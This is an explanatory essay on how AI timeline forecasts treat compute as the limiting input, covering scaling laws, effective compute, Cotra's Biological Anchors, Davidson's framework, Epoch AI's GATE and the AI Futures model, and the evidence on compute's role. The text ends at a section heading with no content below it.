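# Compute as the limiting factor in AI timeline models

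## What does it mean to say that compute is the bottleneck?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing any job that a person does at a computer. Many formal timeline models are based on computing power. The modeller estimates how much the ability requires, projects how much developers will have each year, and finds the first year in which they will have enough. This method dates back to at least 1976, when Hans Moravec estimated that the part of the human brain that handles vision had 1.6 million times the processing power of the computer vision systems of the day. At the pace of Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip), that gap would take about 40 years to close. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), which presents a model of AI and the economy from the research institute Epoch AI, recounts this estimate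 and describes the implied date of 2016 as remarkably accurate.

People who reason this way often say that compute is the bottleneck. This can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others. Telling them apart requires a few definitions.

### Compute and its uses

Compute is the amount of calculation that computer chips do. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that can have fractional parts. A FLOP count is a total, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021, compares a FLOP count to a distance, which takes more or less time to travel depending on the vehicle.

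AI developers do most of this work on accelerators, chips built for parallel arithmetic, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. The benchmark in *GATE* is Nvidia's H100, a GPU that cost about $30,000 and performs around 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 3 × 10²² in a year.

Developers use compute in three ways. Training compute goes into the run or runs that produce a finished model. Experimental compute goes into trial runs that test research ideas. Inference compute goes into running a trained model, either for customers or for the developer's own research. The compute needed for training doesn't grow with use, since the developer can copy the finished model freely, whereas every use of the model requires more inference compute.

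The split between these uses is uneven and changes over time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. It also quotes a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

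### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a simple formula that predicts a model's performance from a few quantities, such as its size and the amount of data it trained on. Performance usually means loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, so a lower loss is better.

The best-known version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

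loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters, the network's adjustable values. D is the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments that the model is trained on. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The term with N is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the term with D is the loss added by finite training data. Training compute is about 6ND operations, or six per parameter per token.

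Hoffmann and colleagues tested the idea by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. That works out to about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, or nearly 19 years on one H100 at full speed and about a week on a thousand of them. An earlier model, Gopher, had used the same amount of compute to train 280 billion parameters on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat it across a wide range of tests.

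The formula shows why, but the constants printed in the 2022 paper need correcting. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and found that the printed constants fitted the data badly, mostly because the 2022 paper had rounded them and partly because the fitting software had stopped too early. The corrected values are E = 1.817, A = 482, a = 0.3478, B = 2,085 and b = 0.3658. With these, the predicted loss is 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher. Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's greater size lowers the size penalty from 0.08 to 0.05, but its smaller amount of training text raises the data penalty from 0.08 to 0.13.

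Any compute budget has a best split between model size and training data. The two exponents are nearly equal, so the best split increases both at about the same rate, and a developer with a hundred times more compute should train a model ten times larger on ten times more text. If developers follow that rule, the corrected constants imply that each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor. This regularity is the main reason forecasters trust compute as an input.

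The scaling formula has limits. It gives the split between model size and training data that minimises loss for a given training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers often train a small model for much longer than this split recommends, because a small model is cheap to run. The exact formula is open to improvement, since a rival form in *Skaling* (2026) has smaller errors on most of the tests reported there. Loss is also an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks, as *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes, let alone for the ability to do a job.

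The loss formula depends on model size and the amount of training data, not directly on compute. Compute limits how far both can grow together, so loss keeps falling smoothly with added compute only while developers can find enough text to train the larger models.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Better methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability, so efficiency triples when that compute falls to a third. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the compute needed to match the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year.

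Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a developer uses 4 times as much training compute as a year ago, and efficiency has tripled, effective compute has grown 12-fold. The new run should perform as well as a run with 12 times last year's compute would have performed using last year's methods. Those growth rates are plausible, but the efficiency figure is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates ranging from 1.5 to 10 times a year, depending on the scale of the runs and how much of the development process the estimate covers. With that range, effective compute in the example would grow between 6-fold and 40-fold.

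Researchers rarely observe efficiency directly. They usually attribute to algorithms whatever improvement extra training compute does not explain, so the estimate also includes gains from better data and anything else that helped. A forecast in effective compute therefore already assumes that ideas and data will keep improving at some projected rate. Multiplying compute by efficiency also assumes that a better method saves the same factor in a small run as in a large one, an assumption Cunningham and colleagues consider refuted.

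### Binding constraints, complements and substitutes

A binding constraint is the input that would raise output most if you had slightly more of it, while more of the other inputs would add little. In a computer, for example, a chip's logic does the arithmetic, memory holds the numbers, and an interconnect carries numbers between them. If the interconnect is slow, the logic sits idle, and a faster logic unit wouldn't help.

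In a hypothetical laboratory, every project needs one researcher, 100 accelerators and one dataset, and none of these can substitute for another. The laboratory starts with 32 researchers, 1,000 accelerators and 20 datasets. Each year the number of researchers is multiplied by 1.5, the number of datasets by 2 and the number of accelerators by 3.

| Year | Projects that researchers allow | Projects that accelerators allow | Projects that datasets allow | Projects completed | Binding input |
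|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 10 | 20 | 10 | Accelerators |
| 1 | 48 | 30 | 40 | 30 | Accelerators |
| 2 | 72 | 90 | 80 | 72 | Researchers |
| 3 | 108 | 270 | 160 | 108 | Researchers |

In year 0 compute is the bottleneck: doubling the accelerators doubles the output, while hiring a hundred more researchers adds nothing. By year 3 the laboratory owns 27,000 accelerators but can use only 10,800 of them. When inputs are needed in fixed proportions, the slowest-growing one always becomes the bottleneck eventually, however plentiful it was at the start. A forecaster who saw output triple along with the accelerators in the first year and extrapolated from that would predict 270 projects for year 3, which is 2.5 times too many.

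The constraint can move again. If software took over the researchers' part of the work in year 3, output would jump from 108 projects to 160 and stop there, because the laboratory would run out of datasets.

Economists call inputs complements when each needs the others in this way, and substitutes when more of one can make up for less of another. The elasticity of substitution measures this, from near 0 for inputs needed in fixed proportions to above 1 for inputs that replace each other readily. When inputs are good substitutes, a shortage of one raises costs but doesn't stop production. Training and inference compute can substitute for each other over a certain range, since a model that has longer to work on a problem can match a better-trained model that answers quickly. *GATE* estimates that each tenfold reduction in training compute requires 10 to 100 times more inference compute to offset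 it. In its worked example, a model from a 10³⁰ FLOP training run, given 100 times more inference compute, performs like one from a 10³¹ FLOP run.

But the range is limited to a few factors of ten. Beyond that, extra running time no longer helps, and only a larger training run does. Two inputs can therefore be substitutes within a certain range and complements beyond it, which makes it hard to settle whether they are substitutes or complements using only data from within that range.

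### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who calls compute the bottleneck may mean that compute *predicts* progress better than anything else a forecaster could measure. They may mean that compute *limits* progress, so that more compute today would speed up progress more than an increase in any other input. Or they may mean that *nothing else limits* progress over the forecast period, because data, electricity, researchers and ideas will each either keep up or turn out not to matter.

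The claim that compute predicts AI progress has the most support. *GATE* rests on it. Erdil and colleagues argue that few factors predict progress as well as compute adjusted for better software. They also list a limitation of their model: a shortage of good data could hold back progress even with abundant compute, which would make the model's automation dates too early. Some of compute's success as a predictor may also come from being easier to measure than an input like "quality of ideas". *Transformative AI and Compute* notes that compute is probably the easiest input to count.

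Compute can predict progress perfectly without limiting it. Suppose the invented laboratory has plenty of datasets and starts with 10 researchers and enough accelerators for 20 projects, and that both triple every year. It completes 10 projects, then 30, then 90, while its accelerators could have supported 20, 60 and 180. Output is always half of what the accelerators allow, so a forecaster could predict it exactly from the accelerator count alone. But an extra accelerator would never have increased output, because the number of researchers was the limit throughout.

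Real growth rates are close to this. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading AI developers grew by a factor of 2 to 3 a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the stock of AI chips grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year. In their own calculation, they assume that researchers and experimental compute both triple each year. The similarity is probably not a coincidence, since the same investors' money pays for both. While the two grow together, a chart of ability against compute cannot show which of them is causing the gains, and a good fit will last only as long as they keep growing together.

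To find out whether compute limits progress, one has to ask what would happen if only compute changed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheap way to do this, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. If doubling compute alone would produce nearly all the gain of doubling both, compute is the binding constraint. Managers may guess badly, and a randomised trial inside a laboratory would be better but expensive.

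Compute could also limit progress and still be a poor predictor of it in practice, because outsiders cannot see how much developers use. Estimates of training compute for models released since 2024 are uncertain.

The claim that compute limits progress is incomplete until someone specifies which kind of compute. A shortage of training compute limits the models a developer can train, a shortage of experimental compute slows the search for better methods, and a shortage of inference compute restricts how much research AI systems can do. A developer can shift accelerators from one use to another, but each accelerator-hour can be used only once, so easing one shortage may worsen another.

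## How do timeline models build the assumption in?

A compute-based forecast compares the effective compute that the target ability requires with the amount that developers will have each year. Suppose the largest training run so far used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the target requires 10³⁰, or 2,000 times more. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, as in the earlier example, then

wait = log(2,000) / log(12) ≈ 3.1 years

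At 6-fold growth, the low end of the cited range, the wait is 4.2 years. Raising the compute requirement can lengthen the wait more than slower growth does. At 10³³ FLOP, the wait is 5.8 years even with 12-fold growth.

| Effective compute required | Wait at 12-fold growth | Wait at 6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 3.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10³³ FLOP | 5.8 years | 8.1 years |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 8.6 years | 12.0 years |

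Each tenfold increase in the compute requirement adds about 11 months to the forecast at the faster growth rate and 15 months at the slower one. Forecasters have some evidence about growth rates, because companies buy chips and publish results. They have much less about the requirement, because nobody has trained such a system, and their guesses are very far apart. An appendix to *GATE* cites two numbers that modellers have used as guides: about 10²⁴ FLOP for the computation a human brain does in its first 30 years, and 10³⁶ FLOP for one modeller's median estimate of the compute needed to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at any cognitive task. Growing from the lower number to the higher one takes 11 years if effective compute increases 12-fold annually and 40 years if it only doubles. The lower number already looks too low for current methods, because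 Chinchilla's training compute came within a factor of two of it in 2022 and the model was nowhere near AGI.

Forecasters can also misread the units. A requirement in effective FLOP assumes the algorithms of some base year, often 2020. If efficiency has tripled every year in the six years since, one FLOP today does as much as 729 did in the base year. A forecaster who forgets this will put the date 2.7 years too late if effective compute grows 12-fold a year.

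### Biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, produced the best-known forecast of this kind. She estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Her report is known as Biological Anchors because she used biology to estimate how much compute the training would require.

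One of the anchors is the computation that a brain performs while a person grows up. For the main ones, Cotra assumed a neural network that takes about as much computation to run as a human brain, then used scaling laws to work out how much data a network of that size must train on. She also had to decide how much work the network would do for each piece of feedback, which she called the effective horizon length. Predicting the next word takes the equivalent of about a second, while learning to manage a research project might take hours of work per piece of feedback, all of which uses compute. Going from one second to one hour multiplies the compute requirement by 3,600, which adds 3.3 years if compute grows 12-fold a year. Cotra's median horizon length in 2020 was several hours.

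She didn't pretend to know which anchor was right, and spread her probability over a wide range of FLOP requirements. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, rejected the comparison with brains altogether.)

For the other side of the comparison, Cotra multiplied three projections together, each of which grows exponentially and then levels off. *Transformative AI and Compute* goes through them in turn:

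- **Price.** The computation that a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years and levels off after a millionfold improvement by 2100. Cotra considered this probably the least informed part of her model.
- **Spending.** A single developer eventually spends up to 1% of the GDP of the largest country, for up to five years. The Manhattan and Apollo projects took about half that share of US GDP for four years.
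- **Algorithms.** The compute needed for a given result halves every two to three years, up to a total gain of between 10-fold and 100,000-fold.

In this model, cheaper chips and better algorithms together multiply effective compute by only 1.7 to 1.9 a year. Any faster growth has to come from bigger budgets, which eventually reach their limit.

Compute directly determines the date in Cotra's model, because it outputs the year when the training run becomes affordable and has no separate step for working out how to do it. The model treats algorithmic progress as a trend that continues regardless of the number of researchers or chips. Data requirements multiply the cost of compute, but the model sets no limit on the supply of data.

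Because of this treatment of data, Cotra saw a reason for longer timelines when Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that a model of a given size should train on much more text. She had fixed the size of the network, so training it on more data would take more compute. Some readers thought the date should instead move closer, since the finding let developers reach the same loss with less compute. Both inferences are valid, because the compute required rises if you hold the size of the network fixed but falls if you hold its performance fixed. Choosing which to hold fixed requires a judgement about brains, which scaling experiments can't settle.

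Between 2020 and 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She gave most weight to a change in what the AI would have to do. She had imagined a system that could do nearly everything a remote scientist does, but now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers could build the rest. A narrower job needs a smaller network and shorter horizons, so her compute requirement fell. She had also underestimated by a factor of nearly 10 how much computation a 2020 dollar could buy, a difference that 12-fold annual growth would cover in 11 months.

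Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that the report's assumptions mostly held up against its critics, but that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". One likely reason the date was off is the algorithms trend. The report's halving time of two to three years makes algorithms 10 to 32 times more efficient over a decade. For language models, *GATE* cites a halving time of about 8 months, which would make algorithms around 33,000 times more efficient if it lasted a decade. Cotra could be right about the importance of scale and still be decades out on the date because of an assumption unrelated to hardware.

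### The compute-centric framework

In Cotra's model AI does nothing to speed up its own arrival until it's finished. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, changed this in 2023 with what he called a compute-centric framework, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as an early formal model of AI takeoff. (Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from somewhat useful to far beyond human ability.)

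Davidson set the requirement in the same way as Cotra, but treated it as the top of a range. The top is the effective compute needed to train AI that can do 100% of the tasks in the economy, with a median of 10³⁶ FLOP. The bottom is the effective compute needed to train AI that can do 20% of them. He called the distance between the two the FLOP gap. As the largest training run grows across this range, AI takes over more tasks, including tasks in hardware and software research. This speeds up the research, making chips cheaper and algorithms better, which raises effective compute further.

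The gap between the compute at which automation begins in earnest and the compute needed to complete it affects when automation starts and how long it takes. If compute starts at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and grows 12-fold a year, and automation begins at 10²⁹ FLOP and is complete at 10³³, it begins after 2.1 years and takes another 3.7 to complete. If the gap is six orders of magnitude instead of four, automation begins after only 0.3 years and takes 5.6 years to complete. Without feedback, automation is complete after 5.8 years in both cases.

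If partly automated research makes effective compute grow twice as fast throughout the gap, the narrow gap ends after 4.0 years and the wide one after 3.1. The more gradual transition ends earlier because AI speeds up research for more of the period.

In this framework, developers produce research using labour and compute, and research gets harder as they go along. This improves on a trend line, but effective compute still determines what AI can do at every point. Two developers with the same effective compute automate the same share of tasks, even if one has much better data about how people do those tasks.

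### GATE

Cotra and Davidson both had to make assumptions about how much money developers would spend. *GATE*, by Erdil and colleagues, instead calculates spending within the model. An imaginary planner divides the world's output each year between consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, hardware research and software research, aiming to make consumption as valuable as possible over the long run. The planner also divides the chips between training and running models. More automation produces more output, some of which pays for more chips.

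Compute determines the date through a formula borrowed from Davidson, which calculates the share of tasks that AI can do from the amount of effective compute. The share stays at its starting value until effective compute reaches the bottom of a range called the gap. Within the gap, each tenfold increase in effective compute raises the share by the same amount. If the gap spans four tenfold increases, each one automates a quarter of the tasks that AI couldn't do at the start. Above the gap, the share is 100%.

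Software research has its own equation:

growth rate of efficiency = θ × (efficiency)^−0.32 × (research spending)^0.14

Here θ is a constant that makes efficiency grow by 70% a year at the start, when research spending is about $5 billion a year. The spending figure is based on a rough assumption of 50,000 researchers paid $100,000 each. The first exponent means that ideas get harder to find, and the second means that extra spending does little to offset this. Once efficiency has risen tenfold, the same spending produces growth less than half as fast, and getting back to 70% would take about 190 times as much money. The model also caps the total efficiency gain. Erdil and colleagues describe this cap as highly speculative, and it is 10,000-fold in their parameter table but 100,000-fold in the text beside it.

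GATE's equation for software research doesn't include chips. The planner can use compute to train and run models but can't allocate it separately to experiments, even though experiments took up most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 by Epoch's own estimate. So if the chip supply stopped, software research in GATE would continue as long as the planner kept paying for it.

The paper is frank about what a single number for effective compute leaves out. Apart from data, its list includes:

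- **Order.** Some steps in training have to happen one after another, and extra chips don't speed them up. Erdil and colleagues cite work by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, who found that moving data between chips could severely limit training runs somewhere beyond 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. The 10³⁰ requirement in the first row of the table above falls inside that range.
- **Scale.** A new method might save a factor of 2 in a tiny model and a factor of 10 in a huge one.
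- **New abilities.** Some methods make existing abilities cheaper without adding any. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, is mostly of this kind. Other methods do the reverse, yet effective compute counts both as the same sort of progress.

The paper acknowledges that these could push the true date in either direction. It also says that researchers don't understand the relationship between cheaper abilities and new ones well enough to model them separately. That is reasonable, but it makes the model's dates least reliable at the frontier, where they matter most.

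The planner's choice of investment was also a problem. In a later essay on how long it takes to build data centres and chip factories, Epoch AI staff wrote that GATE's planner "(dubiously)" finds it optimal to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, about 125 times the $200 billion a year that GATE uses as its starting point.

GATE tries to prevent this by making the cost of adding chips rise steeply with the speed of expansion, because new chip factories take around two years to build. But as the essay points out, the model doesn't explicitly represent projects that have to wait for one another. Real investors are also unsure what they will get for their money, so they tend to spend some and look at the results before deciding whether to spend more. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centres in early 2024, investors and chipmakers were incredulous.

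In the standard version of GATE, the planner is assumed to know in advance how much automation each amount of compute will bring, though an optional setting adds uncertainty. Anyone who was certain that compute was all that stood between them and an automated economy would want to buy an enormous amount of it. The $25 trillion is roughly the investment that follows from taking this assumption literally. Nobody invests on that scale, which suggests that nobody with the money is that certain of the assumption.

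### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in 2025. Its forecasters look closely at what happens inside a research laboratory. The first milestone they predict is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

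The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about 3 to 5 years later than the group's previous model had, in large part because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The model has separate places for three inputs to research:

- **Coding labour** comes from human engineers and AI agents, and turns ideas into experiments that can run.
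- **Experimental compute** runs them.
- **Research taste** is skill at choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. By default, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of a median one. In the group's latest update one of the forecasters, Eli Lifland, raised his estimate for a top researcher to 4 times.

Coding labour and compute together determine how many experiments the laboratory runs, and research taste determines how much it learns from each. These experiments lead to better software, which combines with training compute to produce the next generation of AI.

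With the default settings, coding labour and experimental compute are slight complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87, and each has diminishing returns. If the two start out equally important, a laboratory with ten times more coding labour could run 1.7 times as many experiments, and one with ten times more compute could run 2.0 times as many. Ten times more of both would allow 3.7 times as many. With the same chips, a thousand times more coding labour would raise the number only 4.5-fold, and even an unlimited supply would raise it at most about 90-fold.

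This limit is much softer than the fixed proportions of researchers, accelerators and datasets in the invented laboratory. A shortage of chips slows research without stopping it, and better taste can partly make up for the shortage by getting more out of each experiment. A user can also answer the question from the end of the previous section, at least within the model, by holding back experimental compute while training compute keeps growing, or the reverse, and seeing how the date changes. Cotra's model doesn't allow this comparison because its algorithms improve on schedule regardless.

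The AI Futures Project's latest update, from the summer of 2026, gave compute another role. Previously, its model assumed that better software improved the AI right away. The project now simulates the leading company's training run explicitly, because a new algorithm only helps once someone has trained an AI with it. This change makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

Despite this detail, the automated coder still arrives when effective compute reaches a certain level, and someone has to choose that level. The forecasters originally chose it using time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that a model completes at a given success rate, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. A separate model ties time horizon directly to the growth of compute, but here time horizon is used to set the level of compute required. It's unclear what time horizon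 an automated coder would have, or whether any finite time horizon would be enough.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, lowered the time horizon he requires from three years to one year, at an 80% success rate, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4. If that rate holds, the lower requirement alone brings the forecast date forward by about 6 months.

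Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One forecaster's reaction to one model may account for about a third of Kokotajlo's change. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since he may have little else to react to, but it shows how much the requirement depends on judgment, even in the most detailed of these models.

The summer update added two more ways of setting the requirement. One uses the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which the forecasters like best, uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. They also offer a version simple enough to calculate by hand. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus one doubles every 5 months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which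 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

These inputs are also uncertain. In Anthropic's staff surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. A METR study found uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought these numbers were too low because developers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Corrected for one unusually strong model, the surveys suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would shorten the wait from 21 months to 15.

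But the simplified version doesn't include compute. It extends a trend in what engineers get out of AI, and the forecasters say it gives similar results to the full model. So a forecaster may not need to model compute to predict a date while compute keeps growing at its usual rate. The full model is needed when something departs from the trend, such as a slowdown in chip purchases or a burst of automated research.

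The summer update moved the forecasts slightly earlier again. Brendan Halstead, who published his own for the first time, gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The model had given him 70% and nearly 90%, which he thought was overconfident. His probability rises slowly after 2030, partly because the model reflects the AI Futures Project's expectation that compute and human labour will grow more slowly further out. All these forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

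### Why the modellers chose compute

Compute is easy to count, and there are records of its market price going back decades. When Cotra projected a millionfold improvement in computation per dollar by 2100, she could compare it with the trillionfold improvement of the previous 60 years. There's no equivalent record for good ideas. Data can be counted in words, but it's hard to say how much a million words of expert reasoning are worth compared with a million words of web text.

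Convenience doesn't justify the assumption, but the modellers also give arguments for it. Cotra put an 80% chance on methods from 2020 working if scaled up by a large but not astronomical amount. She later described the fact that deep learning hadn't stalled over the next two years as a modest reason for more confidence. Davidson adopted her method of setting the compute requirement, so his framework depends on much the same assumption.

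*GATE* gives a longer defence, quoting Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that use computation have always beaten methods built on human knowledge. It adds that the recipes from scaling-law research are hard to beat with clever designs tested at small scale, and that Anthropic uses effective compute in its safety policy.

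I don't think these points carry equal weight for forecasting. Sutton's argument is about which methods win in the end. It implies that researchers should look for methods that scale, but not that they'll have found them by the time the chips arrive. Anthropic's use of effective compute shows that it's useful for comparing one model with the next, over gaps much smaller than the factor of 2,000 in the opening example. The scaling results are the strongest of these points, but they are about loss.

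The AI Futures forecasters are the least committed to treating training compute as a single number that determines ability. They write that this "seems increasingly fraught", and their website now defaults to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. They also point out a circularity. To say that a new algorithm is worth three times the compute, you need to know that two models are equally capable, and for that you already need a measure of capability. In their model the two scales are equivalent, because the index rises by a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. The index currently rises by 15 points a year.

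They assume that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Lifland suspects that modelling data properly would lengthen timelines a bit, especially if synthetic data (text that AI generates for training) proves unreliable, and he adjusts his personal forecast for this by hand. This is sensible, but it means that the most sophisticated of these forecasts relies on a hunch to account for a possible data shortage.

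Kokotajlo finds it reassuring that time horizon, uplift and revenue all give about the same date for the automated coder. This agreement is some evidence, but probably less than it looks, because all three methods feed into the same model, with the same projections for compute and labour, and the same few people chose the parameters. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had already seen the simplified uplift model's prediction when he set his uplift parameters.

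## What is the evidence that compute limits AI progress?

Timeline models assume that compute matters, so their results can't be evidence that it does. The evidence has to come from cases where the amount of computing power varied, and such cases go back well before language models.

### Seventy years of AI research

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, describes a pattern he sees throughout the history of AI. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps for a while, but progress levels off, and a more general method that uses far more computation eventually overtakes their approach. In chess, most researchers tried to program human knowledge of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 won by searching through huge numbers of positions. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical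 methods beat systems based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

Sutton's explanation is that available computing power hardly changes during a single research project, so human knowledge looks like the only way to do better. Over a slightly longer period, computation becomes much cheaper, and methods that can use it outperform those that rely on human knowledge. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

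If he is right, hardware was holding AI back during decades when most researchers thought they needed cleverer programs. But he chose his own examples and gives no measurements. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of computing power and performance in five fields, including the two games:

| Field | Gain associated with 10 times more computing power | Share of variation explained | Data points |
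|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 242 points of Elo rating | 88% | 31 |
| Go programs | 246 points of Elo rating | 49% | 104 |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | Error smaller by 0.33 °F | 94% | 22 |
| Predicting protein structure | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| BP's offshore oil exploration | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

In each field, steady improvement required exponential growth in computing power. This would explain why progress felt steady while hardware improved exponentially, and it suggests that progress would slow if hardware growth slowed.

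The percentages are weaker evidence than they look because they come from regressions in which computing power is the only explanatory variable, so they can include the effects of anything else that improved alongside it. In chess, for example, programs improved along with hardware. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer, several years before IBM's Deep Blue reached that level with vastly more computing power. But old programs also play much better on new hardware, so either input could have made up for a lack of the other.

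Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of data can't normally establish cause. They rely instead on experiments that engineers in these fields had already done. For example, the US weather agency can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours to find out whether twice the computing power would improve its forecasts. Nothing else changes, so any improvement must come from the extra computation.

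### What a tenfold increase buys

Hoffmann and colleagues did the equivalent experiment with language models. They used one basic method for all their models, so their scaling law is the best evidence that extra compute causes improvement. But it predicts loss, and forecasters need to predict something closer to ability.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt at that. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. Any single benchmark is useful only for a few years, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%. They therefore fitted one formula to 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

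score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and with α = 1, a model one unit more capable scores 73%. Because the sets of benchmarks used to test different models overlap, the fit places all the models on one scale, even if two of them were never tested on the same benchmark. ECI is a rescaled version of C.

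The ECI formula includes neither release dates nor compute, so any relationship between ECI and compute isn't built in. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch AI's data that ECI rises by about 6.5 points for each natural-log unit of training compute. That is about 4.5 points per doubling, or 15 points per tenfold increase. At the current rate, ECI rises 15 points in about a year.

With this slope you can divide a year's progress between compute and better methods. Assuming that training compute grows 4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold:

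points per year = 6.5 × ln(4) + 6.5 × ln(3) ≈ 9 + 7 = 16

The index has recently risen by 14 to 16 points a year, depending on the period. By this estimate, compute accounts for a little over half of the progress. If training compute stopped growing and methods kept improving at the same rate, progress would slow from 16 points a year to 7.

The agreement is close, but the rise in the index is the only figure that comes from tracking the leading models directly. The others are partly or wholly assumptions:

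- **The slope of 6.5** is an estimate from a comparison of different models. If newer models have both more compute and better methods, some of what it attributes to compute belongs to the methods.
- **Fourfold growth in compute** extends a trend. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of 4 to 5 times a year since 2010, but say there is little data for models since 2024.
- **Threefold growth in efficiency** is a disputed estimate for the first stage of training, and much of it may be better data, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests.
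- **Using the same slope for both** assumes that a tripling of efficiency is worth exactly as much as a tripling of compute.

A rise of 15 points a year requires effective compute to grow 10-fold a year, so any two growth rates that multiply to 10 fit the index equally well.

| Growth in compute | Growth in efficiency | Points from compute | Points from efficiency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 9.0 | 7.1 | 16.2 |
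| 4× | 1.5× | 9.0 | 2.6 | 11.6 |
| 4× | 10× | 9.0 | 15.0 | 24.0 |
| 1.5× | 3× | 2.6 | 7.1 | 9.8 |
| 1.5× | 6.7× | 2.6 | 12.4 | 15.0 |

The 1.5-fold growth in compute in the last two rows is realistic for some periods. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The compute used in the largest training runs grew about 5-fold a year, but those runs didn't always produce the best models.

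One example is o3, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. Three times GPT-4's training compute should add 7 ECI points, or about 0.26 units on Ho and colleagues' scale. But o3 scores 0.91 units higher than GPT-4, so extra training compute accounts for less than a third of the gain. The rest came from better methods and the additional compute o3 uses to answer each question.

### What developers spend their money on

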